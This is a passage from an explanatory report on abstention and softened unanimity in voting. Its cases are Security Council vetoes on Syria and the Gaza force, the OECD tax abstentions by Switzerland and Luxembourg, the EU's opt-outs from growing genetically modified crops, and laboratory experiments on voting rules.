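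The other votes that day support Churkin. Brazil, India and South Africa all abstained, though none of them had Russia's interests in Syria, and South Africa had voted for intervention in Libya seven months earlier. China also used its veto more often after the vote on Resolution 1973. Four of the ten vetoes it cast between 1971 and 2014 came after that vote and concerned Syria, according to a later Stimson Center analysis.

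Before Libya, Russia and China had already vetoed draft resolutions against governments for their conduct at home, on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008. Russia also sold arms to Syria and had a naval facility there, so it had much more to lose than in Libya. China may have vetoed drafts on Syria in good part because Russia did. Reire (2021) notes in *China's Voting Practice at the UN Security Council* that China never vetoed a Syria draft alone and sometimes abstained while Russia vetoed.

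A second draft in February 2012 stated that nothing in it authorised the use of force. India and South Africa now voted in favour, but Russia and China still vetoed it. This is only a partial test of their motives, because the draft supported an Arab League plan under which President Bashar al-Assad would hand power to his deputy. They could therefore claim that it, too, aimed to replace a government. But if they had mainly feared another military intervention, the explicit assurance should have made more difference.

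Russia would therefore probably have protected Assad even without the Libyan war. The war made Russia's vetoes easier to defend, and for a few months it lost the sponsors of the Syria resolutions the support of governments with less at stake. Russia and China still voted to authorise force in December 2012, when they backed an African-led military mission in Mali, whose government had asked for help.

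### Resolution 2803 and the force for Gaza

China and Russia abstained on 17 November 2025 when the Security Council adopted Resolution 2803 by 13 votes to none. The resolution, proposed by the United States, endorsed President Donald Trump's plan for ending the war in Gaza. It welcomed a Board of Peace as the territory's transitional administration and authorised the Board to set up an International Stabilization Force. Israel would withdraw as the force established control, on a timetable tied to disarmament.

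Russia and China abstained for reasons similar to those of 2011. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), China's representative objected that the text was vague on the structure and terms of reference of both the Board and the force, that it gave the UN no effective role, and that the United States had rushed the consultations. Russia, which had drafted a rival text, complained that the resolution left out the two-state solution. It warned that giving the force peace-enforcement tasks could make the force a party to the conflict, and said that no potential troop contributor had agreed to such tasks. The Palestinian Authority and several Arab governments supported the American text, so a veto would again have set Russia and China against governments in the region.

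Several governments that voted in favour had similar doubts. Slovenia wanted clear terms of reference for the Board, and Pakistan regretted that the text did not include its proposals for a clear path to Palestinian statehood. Panama's representative said that the perfect was the enemy of the good.

A year later the force had still not entered Gaza. On 29 November 2026 Israel approved a limited pilot deployment and signed an agreement on the troops' legal status. According to Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?*, Israel's security cabinet had reportedly approved a deployment in July, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put it on hold under pressure from far-right ministers. ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Officials Brief Trump And UN On Gaza Developments* (2026) reports that Israel's foreign minister said the troops would come from Morocco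 and Uganda.

Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's representative for Gaza, told the Council the next day that all hostages had returned and that more aid was arriving. Palestinian factions had agreed in July to a plan for giving up their weapons, which Israel had not accepted. Mladenov blamed both sides for delays and said that Israeli strikes were still killing civilians, according to Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*. Noroeste's *Israel da luz verde a una fuerza internacional en Gaza* reports that Gaza's health ministry counted 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire of October 2025. The Board had mobilised only $280 million of the $17 billion that donors had promised it. Netanyahu blamed Hamas for the slow progress and said that the test was now its "verified action, not words", according to JNS's *Netanyahu reaffirms Israel's commitment to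 Board of Peace* (2026).

These events give some support to China's complaint about vagueness. Israel says the pilot will concentrate on disarming Hamas, but the Council's mandate also covers protecting civilians and training Palestinian police. Clearer terms of reference might have narrowed that disagreement, but they would not have made Israel open the border sooner. Russia's fear that the force would become a party to the conflict cannot be tested until the troops arrive.

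Russia and China have more control than they had over Libya. The resolution requires a written report every six months, and its authorisation expires on 31 December 2027. The United States will need a new resolution to keep the force in place after that, and either Russia or China can veto it.

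## Switzerland, Luxembourg and the OECD's 1998 report on tax competition

A member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich market economies, is not bound by a decision on which it abstained, unlike a member of the UN Security Council. Switzerland and Luxembourg abstained in April 1998, when the OECD adopted a plan against harmful tax competition that included opening bank records to tax authorities. Both had large banking industries that relied on secrecy, and abstaining let them keep that business while the other 27 members accepted the plan. They gave way only in 2009, under pressure that had little to do with the OECD's voting rules.

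### How abstention works at the OECD

Under Article 6 of the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), OECD members take decisions and make recommendations by "mutual agreement", unless they unanimously agree otherwise for special cases. Each member has one vote and can block a proposal by voting no. If a member abstains, the proposal can still pass, and it then applies "to the other Members but not to the abstaining Member". Decisions are binding on members under Article 5, but recommendations are not.

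A dissenter has to do less under this rule than under the EU's constructive abstention. An OECD member needs no formal declaration to be exempt, and no number of abstentions defeats a proposal. The convention also lacks the EU treaty's duty not to impede what the others have decided, and contains only a general promise, in Article 3, to "co-operate closely". Other governments therefore could not argue at the OECD, as they could have under the EU rule, that secret bank accounts in Luxembourg impeded their efforts against tax evasion.

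The drafters recognised that some decisions cannot apply to only part of the membership. Under Article 16, the Council, in which all members sit, must be unanimous to invite a new country to join. It may unanimously permit abstention on an invitation, but the decision then applies to all members, including those that abstain. The drafters made no similar exception for measures that work badly unless every member takes part.

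### What the 1998 report asked of members

In May 1996 ministers asked the OECD for measures against harmful tax competition, and the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, endorsed the request. They worried that financial and other service businesses could easily move to wherever taxes were lowest, leaving governments to raise more from taxes on wages and consumption.

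The OECD's *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998) treats low taxes as harmful only when they are combined with other features, such as ring-fencing, in which a country offers foreigners a low rate that it denies its own residents. Other such features are opaque tax arrangements and a refusal to give other governments information about the people who benefit.

On 9 April 1998 the OECD Council adopted the *Recommendation on Counteracting Harmful Tax Competition*, which contains 19 recommendations. Members were to introduce no new harmful tax regimes, list their existing ones within two years and remove the harmful features within five. They were also to review their bank laws "with a view to removing impediments" to access by tax authorities, and to exchange more information about transactions in tax havens. None of this was legally binding, but the Council also set up a forum in which governments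 would examine each other's tax rules, so a member that had accepted the plan would have to defend its rules to the others.

### What the two governments said

Luxembourg and Switzerland each attached a statement to the report. Luxembourg complained that the report did not fulfil the ministers' request because it covered financial services but left out industry and commerce. It suspected that the real purpose was to abolish bank secrecy, which it did not think necessarily led to harmful competition. It also wanted countries with dependencies to do more about tax havens there. It named no countries, but the remark fitted Britain best, since several British territories were on the list of havens that the OECD later published.

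Switzerland argued that some tax competition is useful because it discourages governments from taxing too heavily. It objected to treating a lower rate as a sign of harm, saying this protected high-tax countries. Four of the five recommendations it singled out concerned reporting foreign income, opening bank records, exchanging information and helping other states collect their taxes. The fifth set up the forum and the guidelines for removing harmful regimes.

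Both governments offered withholding taxes as an alternative to exchanging information. Under a withholding tax, a bank or borrower deducts tax from interest before paying it, so the state collects the money without learning who the saver is. Switzerland pointed out that its rate was the highest in the OECD. But that rate applied mainly to income from Swiss sources, so a German who held foreign bonds through a Zurich bank could avoid it. Switzerland also said that it helped other countries pursue tax fraud. Under Swiss law, however, failing to declare income was not fraud, and most tax evaders with hidden accounts had done only that.

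Switzerland said that it had seriously considered using its veto but had abstained "in order not to prevent their adoption by other OECD Member countries". Either Switzerland or Luxembourg could have stopped the plan. Both declared that they would not be bound by it.

### Why the exemption was valuable

When Austria abstained from funding weapons for Ukraine, it gained no advantage over the states that paid. But a state that abstains from a restriction may profit when the others comply with it.

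Suppose a saver earns €5,000 a year in interest and owes 40% of it in tax at home. She saves €2,000 a year by hiding the account from her tax office. If ten countries offer secret accounts, they share the business of savers like her. If eight of them then open their records, some savers will declare their income, but others will move their money to the remaining two. Those two gain customers without changing anything, which gives each of the eight a reason to regret its decision.

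The OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) warned that reforming only members' tax regimes could shift activity to economies outside the organisation and give them an unwarranted advantage. The warning applied equally to Switzerland and Luxembourg, two members that had declined to be bound. Switzerland had predicted in its own statement that a repressive approach would make offshore centres more attractive.

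Eden and Kudrle (2005) describe a type of haven that depends on secrecy and specialises in helping individuals evade income tax. They call Switzerland the "classic practitioner" and name Luxembourg among the later ones. Swiss bank secrecy long predated 1998, so most of the hidden money in Switzerland cannot have come there because of the OECD's plan. Rival havens were also slow to give up secrecy, so few savers had to move at first. Abstaining mainly let both countries keep their existing business, with the prospect of a larger share if the plan worked elsewhere.

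### What they still had to do

Switzerland and Luxembourg abstained in 1998 (Owen 2004, in *Offshore Survey*), but the forum still reviewed their tax regimes along with everyone else's. By 2000 it had identified 47 potentially harmful regimes in member countries, five of them in the two abstaining states. Governments later abolished or began to phase out 18 of these and amended 14, and the OECD's tax committee judged 13 harmless. According to USINFO (2004), the only two still under discussion in March 2004 were Switzerland's 50/50 practice, which concerned the taxation of what the forum had called administrative companies, and Luxembourg's 1929 holding company regime.

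The other three Swiss and Luxembourg regimes on the list had therefore dropped out of dispute. Review by other governments seems to have had some influence even on states that had no obligations under the plan. Luxembourg still cited its abstention, and the reasons for it, when the committee complained that the changes to its 1929 regime did not provide for effective exchange of information (OECD 2004). Switzerland went a little further and was ready to exchange information about holding companies through its tax treaties with individual countries.

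Luxembourg's abstention did not protect its 1929 regime from EU state aid law. In 2006 the European Commission found that the regime was unlawful state aid, and Luxembourg phased it out by the end of 2010.

### The effect on other tax havens

The two abstentions also made it harder to persuade countries outside the OECD. In 2000 the organisation published a list of 35 tax havens, mostly small islands or territories, and threatened co-ordinated measures against those that refused to co-operate. Critics could ask why Barbados or Vanuatu should give up practices that Switzerland had kept.

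Belgium and Portugal abstained from the OECD's progress report of November 2001. The ITIO, a group of offshore centres, said that over a tenth of OECD members were now refusing to do what the organisation demanded of small countries, according to BFSB's *OECD progress report ITIO still questions level playing field* (2001). This was unfair to Belgium and Portugal, which still stood by the 1998 and 2000 reports, as Inland Revenue's *OECD report on tax havens released* (2001) shows. They objected to a 2001 change that eased the OECD's demands on havens but kept the ring-fencing test for its own members.

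The criticism had some effect. In OECD (2001), the tax committee conceded that any co-ordinated measures would not apply to unco-operative havens earlier than to OECD members with harmful regimes. It also stopped requiring havens to show that businesses registered there had substantial local activity. The criticism was not the only cause of this retreat, because the new US administration had withdrawn its support for much of the project that May. LSE's *The OECD and the lost battle to impose sanctions on tax havens* lists the charge of hypocrisy over Switzerland and Luxembourg as one of several arguments that forced the OECD to abandon key parts of its plan.

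Still, the number of non-members committed to transparency and exchange of information rose from 11 in 2001 to 33 by early 2004. Only Andorra, Liechtenstein, Liberia, Monaco and the Marshall Islands remained on the list of unco-operative havens. Switzerland and Luxembourg had declined much the same commitment but were not listed. The formal reason was that the OECD counted a jurisdiction as a haven only if it imposed little or no tax, and both countries had ordinary tax systems. For a foreigner hiding an account, however, a bank in Zurich differed little from one in Liechtenstein.

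### From abstention to automatic exchange

Tax decisions in the EU require unanimity, so Luxembourg had a veto there as well. When the EU agreed in 2003 to tax cross-border interest, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium won the right to withhold tax instead of reporting savers' names. Luxembourg also insisted that Switzerland and other competitors adopt equivalent measures. Switzerland agreed, and the arrangements took effect in July 2005. They subjected the two rivals to similar rules but left bank secrecy in place. Savers could also avoid the tax by holding money through a company or moving it into investments that paid no interest.

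That year the OECD revised its model tax treaty so that a state could no longer refuse a request for information merely because a bank held it. Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium entered reservations, which let them keep their old policy. In March 2008 the Swiss finance minister, Hans-Rudolf Merz, told parliament that foreign critics would break their teeth on Swiss bank secrecy.

In February 2009 UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, admitted helping American clients to evade tax. It paid $780 million and gave the US authorities the names of some of them. The financial crisis had also left large governments short of revenue, and the G20, a group of major economies, was preparing to name unco-operative countries at a summit in London. On 13 March Switzerland and Luxembourg both agreed to exchange information on request. In April the OECD placed them on an intermediate "grey list" of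 countries that had accepted this standard but not yet implemented it. Both left the list within months by signing the required 12 agreements.

In nearly eleven years, no member had persuaded Switzerland or Luxembourg through the OECD's own procedures. The United States could threaten a Swiss bank with prosecution and the loss of its American business, and the G20 could threaten sanctions, both without Swiss consent.

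Exchange on request was still a modest concession, because a tax office had to identify a particular taxpayer and show why the information was likely to matter. It could not ask a bank for all its German customers. Automatic exchange removed that obstacle by requiring banks to report foreigners' accounts every year. The United States led the way with a 2010 law that threatened to withhold 30% of certain American payments to foreign banks that did not report their American clients. In 2014 Switzerland and Luxembourg endorsed an OECD declaration in favour of automatic exchange. Luxembourg began exchanging data under the new global standard in 2017 and Switzerland in 2018, when it sent other governments details of about two million accounts.

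The cost of the delay to other countries is hard to estimate. OECD (2001) describes the damage to tax revenue and taxpayers' confidence but does not put a figure on it. A reliable estimate would require knowing how much money savers hid, how much tax they would otherwise have paid, and how much of the money would have gone to Singapore or the Caribbean if Swiss and Luxembourg banks had opened their records sooner.

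### If Switzerland or Luxembourg had voted no

If either state had vetoed the plan in 1998, the other 27 could still have acted. The EU had adopted its own code of conduct on business taxation in December 1997, with Luxembourg's agreement, and the G7 was also interested in the subject. Governments could also have written exchange of information into their bilateral treaties. But they would have lacked the OECD's forum, at least for a time, and probably its list of havens. The forum's work with non-members produced a model agreement on exchanging information, which the OECD drew on when it revised its tax treaty in 2005. The G20 could then use the OECD's standard when it wanted one to impose in 2009.

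The two abstentions thus helped to create rules that later applied to Switzerland and Luxembourg themselves. A veto would not necessarily have served them better, since it would have angered 27 trading partners and left rival havens free to keep their own secrecy. Abstaining did them less harm and preserved secrecy, their banks' main attraction, for another decade.

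## EU approval of genetically modified crops and the national opt-out of 2015

Switzerland and Luxembourg obtained their exemption from the OECD's plan by abstaining. With genetically modified (GM) crops, the EU offered governments an exemption first, hoping they would then stop voting against approvals. Since 2015, a member state has been able to prevent GM crops from being grown on its territory even if the EU has approved them for cultivation. Seventeen of the 28 states promptly did so for their whole territory. In March 2017, 13 of those 17 still voted against approving two new kinds of GM maize.

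EU states vote on GM crops by qualified majority, not by unanimity, so no government has a veto it could agree not to use. This case is still closer than any earlier one to a vote on whether to permit a technology that some states consider unsafe. Nobody may grow or sell a GM crop until the EU approves it, and several governments oppose approvals at least partly on safety grounds.

### Approval without a majority

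A company applies through a national authority to sell a crop for food or animal feed, for processing, or for cultivation. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, assesses whether the crop is safe for people and animals and, if farmers are to grow it, for the environment. If EFSA's opinion is favourable, the European Commission drafts an approval, and officials from all member states vote on it in a standing committee. A qualified majority can approve or reject the draft. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee, where the states vote again under the same rule. If there is still no qualified majority, the Commission decides.

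That last step has become normal. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler 2015) covers the votes on 50 GM crops between 2003 and 2015. The states reached a qualified majority in one of 61 ballots in the standing committee and in none of the 57 at the second stage, which ministers in the Council originally handled. By then the EU had approved 61 GM crops for import and processing but only one for cultivation, while the United States had approved 115 for cultivation.

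Abstentions contribute to these deadlocks. A draft is rejected only if a qualified majority votes against it, so a government that abstains makes rejection harder. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement*, therefore describe abstention as a softer form of approval that also lets a government deny responsibility for the outcome. Under unanimity, a deadlock leaves the existing rules in place, but the Commission can approve a GM crop even when member states cannot agree.

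The process can still take decades. In 2001 the American seed company Pioneer applied for approval for farmers to grow maize 1507, which resists the corn borer, an insect pest, and tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. In 2005 EFSA found that the proposed use would not harm health or the environment, a conclusion it has repeated several times. The Commission kept delaying, and Pioneer twice won cases against it in the EU's courts, the second time in 2013. In February 2014 nineteen states opposed approval and five supported it, but the nineteen fell short of a qualified majority, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017).

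Jean-Claude Juncker, who became the Commission's president later that year, objected that the Commission was "legally forced" to approve GM products that a clear majority of states opposed. The Commission may have had more freedom than he suggested. In a statement that GMWatch (2017) reproduced, Friends of the Earth cited advice from the Commission's own lawyers that the Commission could withdraw a draft at any stage. But the court rulings made it risky to leave an application undecided.

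### What the directive allows

Until 2015 farmers could grow an approved crop anywhere in the EU. A government that wanted to stop them usually invoked a safeguard clause, which allowed a temporary national ban if new information pointed to a risk to health or the environment. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave governments two more ways to prevent a crop's cultivation.

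The first way to opt out is available while a company's application or renewal is pending. A government has 45 days from EFSA's opinion to demand that the approval exclude all or part of its territory, and it does not have to give reasons. The Commission passes the demand to the company, and the approval leaves that territory out unless the company insists on its original application within 30 days.

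If the company does insist, or if the government made no demand in time, the government can impose its own ban once the EU has approved the crop. It then needs compelling grounds, such as those listed in the directive: environmental policy, town and country planning, land use, socioeconomic impacts, agricultural policy, the need to keep GM material out of other products, and public policy, though a government cannot rely on public policy alone. The ban must be proportionate, and the government must send a draft to the Commission and wait 75 days before adopting it. The Commission can comment on the draft but cannot stop it.

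None of these grounds may conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. A government may argue that GM maize would make it too expensive for organic farmers to keep their maize pure, or that it would interfere with a plan to protect a local habitat, but not that the maize is more dangerous than EFSA found. The directive's preamble explains that the EU has chosen one level of protection, which requires one scientific assessment that national bans should not interfere with. A government with new evidence of danger can still use the safeguard clause. But a government that weighs the existing evidence more cautiously than EFSA did cannot give that as its reason, although many disagreements about safety are of this kind.

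Governments could use the first route until 3 October 2015 for approvals already granted or pending. Nineteen did so, 17 of them for their whole territory, according to DW's *EU states request GMO opt-out* (2015). Germany made an exception for research. NFU's *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs* lists the other two as Belgium, on behalf of Wallonia, and Britain, on behalf of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Greenpeace calculated in 2017 that new approvals would apply in only nine states, plus England, Flanders and Brussels, so the companies apparently objected to none of the requests and none of the 19 governments had to defend its grounds.

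The opt-outs did not change what farmers grew. The only GM crop they could legally plant was MON810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto. None of the five states where farmers were growing it opted out, as the US Department of Agriculture noted in World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation* (2015).

### The bargain that each side expected

Ministers presented the directive as a matter of national choice. Jānis Dūklavs, the Latvian agriculture minister who chaired the Council's negotiations, said that it respected the preferences of citizens and farmers (Council of the EU, 2015). But the preamble also describes the new freedom as "likely to improve the process for authorisations". The Commission expected governments to be less opposed to letting others grow a crop if they could keep it out of their own territory. The Conversation's *GM crops* (2015) reported that seed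 companies hoped for the same, and also wanted governments to drop their safeguard bans, which fed public concern about safety. When negotiators settled the text in December 2014, The Scientist's *Europe Softens on GM Crops* reported that crops delayed for years in the authorisation process were now likely to move towards the market.

Opponents of GM crops had reason to fear the same bargain. A government that could keep a crop out of its own fields might stop contesting EFSA's assessment, and the crop would then be grown elsewhere with its risks unresolved. The Green group in the European Parliament (Greens/EFA) complained in *GMO authorisation* that approvals were still proceeding "in spite of flawed risk assessments", and doubted that the opt-outs' legal basis would withstand lawsuits from biotechnology companies.

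Under the 2015 directive, a government can exclude its territory and still vote against approving the crop, because its exemption does not depend on its vote. In foreign policy, by contrast, a state that abstains constructively is released from a decision only by letting it pass.

### The votes on maize in 2017

The first test came on 27 January 2017, when the standing committee voted on maize 1507, Bt11 (a similar maize from Syngenta), and renewing the approval of MON810. The appeal committee voted on all three on 27 March. The table compares the two votes on maize 1507 with governments' positions in February 2014, when they stated their intentions without a formal vote. The totals come from CAP Reform and GMWatch, and the last row matches them with the list of opt-outs.

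| Position on maize 1507 | February 2014 | January 2017 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Against | 19 | 13 | 16 |
| Abstaining | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Against, among the 17 states with a full opt-out | 16 | 11 | 13 |

In January the Commission's hope looked partly justified. Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands, which had all opted out, moved from opposition to support, and Croatia and Malta moved from opposition to abstention. But Italy and Lithuania voted against the maize again in March, so only three of the 16 opponents that went on to opt out in full had softened their position by the final vote. Two of the three opponents without an opt-out had also softened theirs, as Romania voted in favour and Slovakia abstained. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that the opt-out caused these shifts.

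The Dutch vote is the best candidate for a real effect of the opt-out. Smart and colleagues found that the Netherlands had supported approval in every second-stage ballot they counted, so its opposition in 2014 was unusual. The opt-out may have removed a worry about growing the maize at home, or the Dutch government may have returned to its usual position.

The votes also suggest that governments did not trade away their objections, as had been feared. Most of those with an opt-out kept voting against crops that nobody could have grown on their territory. But the opt-outs made it easier for the Commission to argue that approving the maize would impose nothing on the states that opposed it. When the Commission announced after the March vote that the decision now fell to it, it pointed out that 17 states had opted out in full and two in part, according to Farmtario's *EU nations vote against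 GM crops, but not enough to block them*.

Germany mattered more to the result than any state that changed its vote. The 16 states that voted no in March had about 47% of the EU's population, and the six that abstained had 22%, of which Germany accounted for about 16 percentage points. If all six had voted no, the opponents would have passed the 65% mark and rejected the new maizes, but they could not have reached it without Germany. Germany had opted out in full, but it had also abstained in 2014, before the opt-out existed.

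In February 2017 the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions when calculating the majority in the appeal committee. Mühlböck and Tosun thought it unlikely to pass unchanged, and it stalled. The change would not have settled the March vote anyway, because the opponents had only about 61% of the population of the states that voted yes or no.

### Why the opt-out changed so few votes

An article in The Conversation, drawing on interviews with member states' representatives in 2015, suggested that the opt-out would make some governments less likely to impose safeguard bans but have "little to no impact on votes". Governments may feel obliged to take the same position on a crop in Brussels as at home. The article warned that companies might then stop agreeing to exclude territories, since they would get nothing in return.

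Smart and colleagues made a similar forecast from the voting record. They found that a state's identity explained its votes much better than the type of crop, its engineered trait or its intended use. Intended use matters most here because most of the votes concerned imports. If governments voted much the same way on GM soybeans for animal feed as on maize for planting, their main concern can't have been GM crops in their own fields, and a right to ban cultivation there would not satisfy them.

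Domestic politics probably explains more. Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, studied the Council's votes on GM products from 2004 to 2014. Ministers were less likely to support approval when their public was more worried about GM products, and ministers from green parties were more likely to oppose it. Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Luxembourg voted against every application. An Austrian voter who distrusts GM maize is unlikely to want her minister to approve it for Spain. A government also risks little by voting no, since everyone expects the Commission to decide in the end.

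Some of these governments may also have believed that the maize was unsafe for anyone, in which case exempting their own territory would not have resolved their objection. The votes do not show how many believed this. EFSA's repeated conclusions weigh against that belief, though its recommendations on maize 1507 have become more nuanced over time. Environmental groups still argued that the new maizes might kill butterflies and moths as well as pests.

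The Commission does not appear to have approved either maize since, and MON810 remains the only GM crop that European farmers can plant. It is grown mostly in Spain and Portugal. In 2013 a court annulled the Commission's 2010 approval of a GM potato. The Commission has continued to approve GM crops for import after similar split votes. Its reluctance over cultivation is understandable, since the European Parliament had voted by a large majority against all three maizes in late 2016, and with 19 states wholly or partly closed, there was little market to open. Opponents of cultivation have largely got what they wanted, but mainly because the Commission chose not to use its power.

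### Food, feed and the new genomic techniques

In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed, which would have let a government ban their use on its territory after the EU had approved them. Parliament rejected the proposal that October by 577 votes to 75. Many members thought it unworkable, because goods move freely within the EU and a national ban on GM feed might require border checks. European livestock farmers also depend on imported soybeans, many of them genetically modified. Opponents of GM products and supporters of the single market had different reasons to vote against the proposal.

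The EU has since written new rules for plants that breeders alter by newer methods, such as gene editing, without adding genes from species that could not cross with them. The Commission's first draft, in 2023, would have removed the cultivation opt-out for all of these plants. Governments restored it for some of them in their negotiating position of March 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal that December. Parliament adopted the regulation in June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The European Commission says it will apply from July 2028.

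The new rules divide the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) exempts them entirely from GM law. Category 2 covers the rest, including any plant engineered to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment and approval, and governments can ban their cultivation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

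A government that thinks a category 1 plant is unsafe has far fewer ways to object. It cannot opt out, and there is no approval to vote against, because the authorities check only whether the plant meets the criteria for the category. Under the regulation, this check "does not involve any risk assessment". The government could vote against the regulation as a whole in the Council, but a qualified majority could outvote it. Farmers who want to avoid the plants will be able to identify them because seed bags must carry a label.

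The reason for the change is that category 1 plants should be no riskier than conventional ones. If that is right, governments lose little, but those that doubt it have lost both their vote on each plant and their exemption.

### Pollen, seed and grain

A national opt-out applies only within that country, but pollen and seed can cross its borders. Wind carries maize pollen, which can fertilise ordinary maize in the next field, and machinery and lorries spill seed. The organic farmers' association IFOAM complained in 2017 that growing GM crops raised the risk of contamination and the costs of farmers who wanted to avoid GM crops.

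The directive tries to deal with this by requiring states where farmers grow the crop to take measures in border areas. Since April 2017 they have had to avoid contaminating neighbours that ban the crop, unless geography makes the measures unnecessary. A state that has opted out therefore depends on its neighbour to enforce them. In January 2017 the campaign group GM Freeze objected that nothing was yet in place to protect such states, according to Sustain's *Narrow majority votes down EC move to extend GM*.

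The duty also applies only at borders between member states. Wallonia had opted out while Flanders had not, and the directive leaves it to Belgium to protect Walloon farmers from genetically modified maize grown in Flanders.

These gaps are probably manageable for maize. Most of its pollen falls close to the field, so a strip of ordinary maize along the border would catch most of the pollen. Maize also has almost no wild relatives in Europe to cross with, and the plants rarely survive a winter untended. Oilseed rape would be much harder to contain, because its seeds can lie dormant in the soil for years and it crosses with wild plants. Insects that evolve resistance to the maize's protein could also fly into a country that had banned the crop, which would make sprays containing similar proteins less effective for farmers there.

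Governments can use the opt-out to ban the planting of a GM crop, but not to keep out grain grown elsewhere. Under the directive, a cultivation ban must not affect the free circulation of approved GM products, so a country that forbids its farmers to grow maize 1507 would still have to let in grain from a neighbour that allowed it, provided the EU had approved the grain for food or feed. A ban therefore removes most of the danger for a government worried about butterflies, but does not help one worried about the people or animals that eat the maize.

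## What voting models and laboratory experiments predict

The EU's opt-out from growing GM crops did not settle all the doubts of the governments that used it. A dissenting vote can protect the state that casts it and also warn the others that the proposal may be a mistake. Economists have modelled both effects, and in many situations their results favour softened unanimity over plain unanimity. But if abstentions do not count against a proposal, a body can approve something that its members' combined evidence shows to be too dangerous.

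### A third ballot

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) models a group that must either adopt a reform or keep the status quo. The reform is good or bad with equal probability, and nobody knows which. Each member privately receives a signal, such as an intelligence report or a test result, which is more likely to be favourable if the reform is good. Most members want to adopt a good reform and reject a bad one. But any member may have a private reason to prefer the status quo whatever the evidence, and the others cannot tell who does.

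In the model, members voting under plain unanimity can only consent or veto, and the reform passes if everyone consents. Majority rule with a veto adds a third ballot, dissent, which counts against the reform but cannot block it alone. The reform then passes if nobody vetoes it and enough members consent, for example a simple majority.

An example with three members, each with a signal that is right two times in three, helps show what the third ballot adds. Given this evidence, they do best to adopt the reform if at least two signals are favourable. Under unanimity, the vote of a member with an unfavourable signal affects the outcome only if the other two consent, in which case they probably had favourable signals. Two favourable signals outweigh one unfavourable one, so the member has a reason to consent as well. But if everyone always reasoned this way, consent would reveal nothing about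 anyone's signal, and the member would do better to trust its own. In equilibrium, members with unfavourable signals consent a little under a third of the time.

Under unanimity, the group rejects many good reforms and still adopts some bad ones. It makes the correct choice about 65% of the time, compared with 74% if the members could pool their signals. Bouton and colleagues say that unanimity leads to the right decision about 88% of the time, which appears to be the ratio of 65% to 74%.

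When members can consent, dissent or veto, a member can dissent after an unfavourable signal and consent after a favourable one. The majority of ballots then matches the majority of signals, and the group is right 74% of the time. A member with a private reason to block can still veto. The others can ignore that possibility when they vote, because a veto blocks the proposal however they vote.

The main theorem covers groups whose members all weigh the two kinds of mistake the same way. In such a group, each member, knowing its own signal and motives, can expect to do at least as well under majority rule with a veto as under unanimity. The two rules perform equally well when one unfavourable signal is strong enough to outweigh favourable signals from everyone else, because a member with such a signal ought to veto. Otherwise, some members do strictly better under majority rule with a veto.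 By a second theorem, for any group size and accuracy of signals, some required number of consents lets the group decide as well as if it had pooled all its members' information. That number varies with the accuracy of the signals, so no single number is best for every decision.

The improvement also depends on members using the third ballot. If each member expects no one else to dissent, a single dissent cannot change the result, and the group can settle into voting as it would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this unlikely because it leaves members worse off and a few stray dissents would disrupt it.

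The model also assumes that members cannot tell each other what they know. If they all want the same thing and can talk freely, they can share their signals before the vote, and the voting rule matters little. Governments often can't do this, because information is secret, time is short or their interests differ. Bouton and colleagues cite Rwanda, where several key actors knew before the genocide of 1994 that militias were training and storing weapons. Nobody shared this intelligence with the Security Council when it took its main decisions. A third ballot would have been a poor substitute for sharing it, since a dissent shows that a member has doubts but not why.

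### The experiments in Bonn

The same economists tested the theory at the University of Bonn in 2012 (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016, *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*). They ran 48 sessions with 18 students each, 864 people in all. Each session lasted 50 rounds, and in every round the computer divided the students into two new groups of nine. It then chose a blue or a red jar for each group with equal probability and showed each student one ball from that jar. In the main version, 70% of the balls matched the colour of their jar.

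Group members voted, without talking, on which jar the computer had chosen. Red was the status quo, so a veto made the group's decision red. Every member earned 100 points if the group was right and 10 if it was wrong. Five randomly chosen rounds determined the payment, which averaged €12.99.

Each session used one of four voting rules: simple majority, unanimity, majority with a veto, and what the experimenters called constructive abstention. The fourth rule was the same as the third but with different labels. Its buttons were "blue", "abstain" and "red". "Red" vetoed the blue decision, while "abstain" had the same effect as an ordinary red vote under the third rule.

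The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the last 25 rounds, after they had time to learn. The predictions assume that students follow the theory's voting strategy.

| Voting rule | Errors in the main version | Predicted | Errors when one red ball is decisive | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 9.9% | 29.3% | 24.2% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
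| Unanimity | 38.3% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Constructive abstention | 36.3% | 9.9% | 15.7% | 6.3% |

In the main version, groups made about three times as many errors under unanimity as under majority with a veto. Nearly all of the difference came from cases where most of the balls were blue but someone vetoed. Students also vetoed more often under unanimity than the theory predicts, after 47% of red balls rather than 23%.

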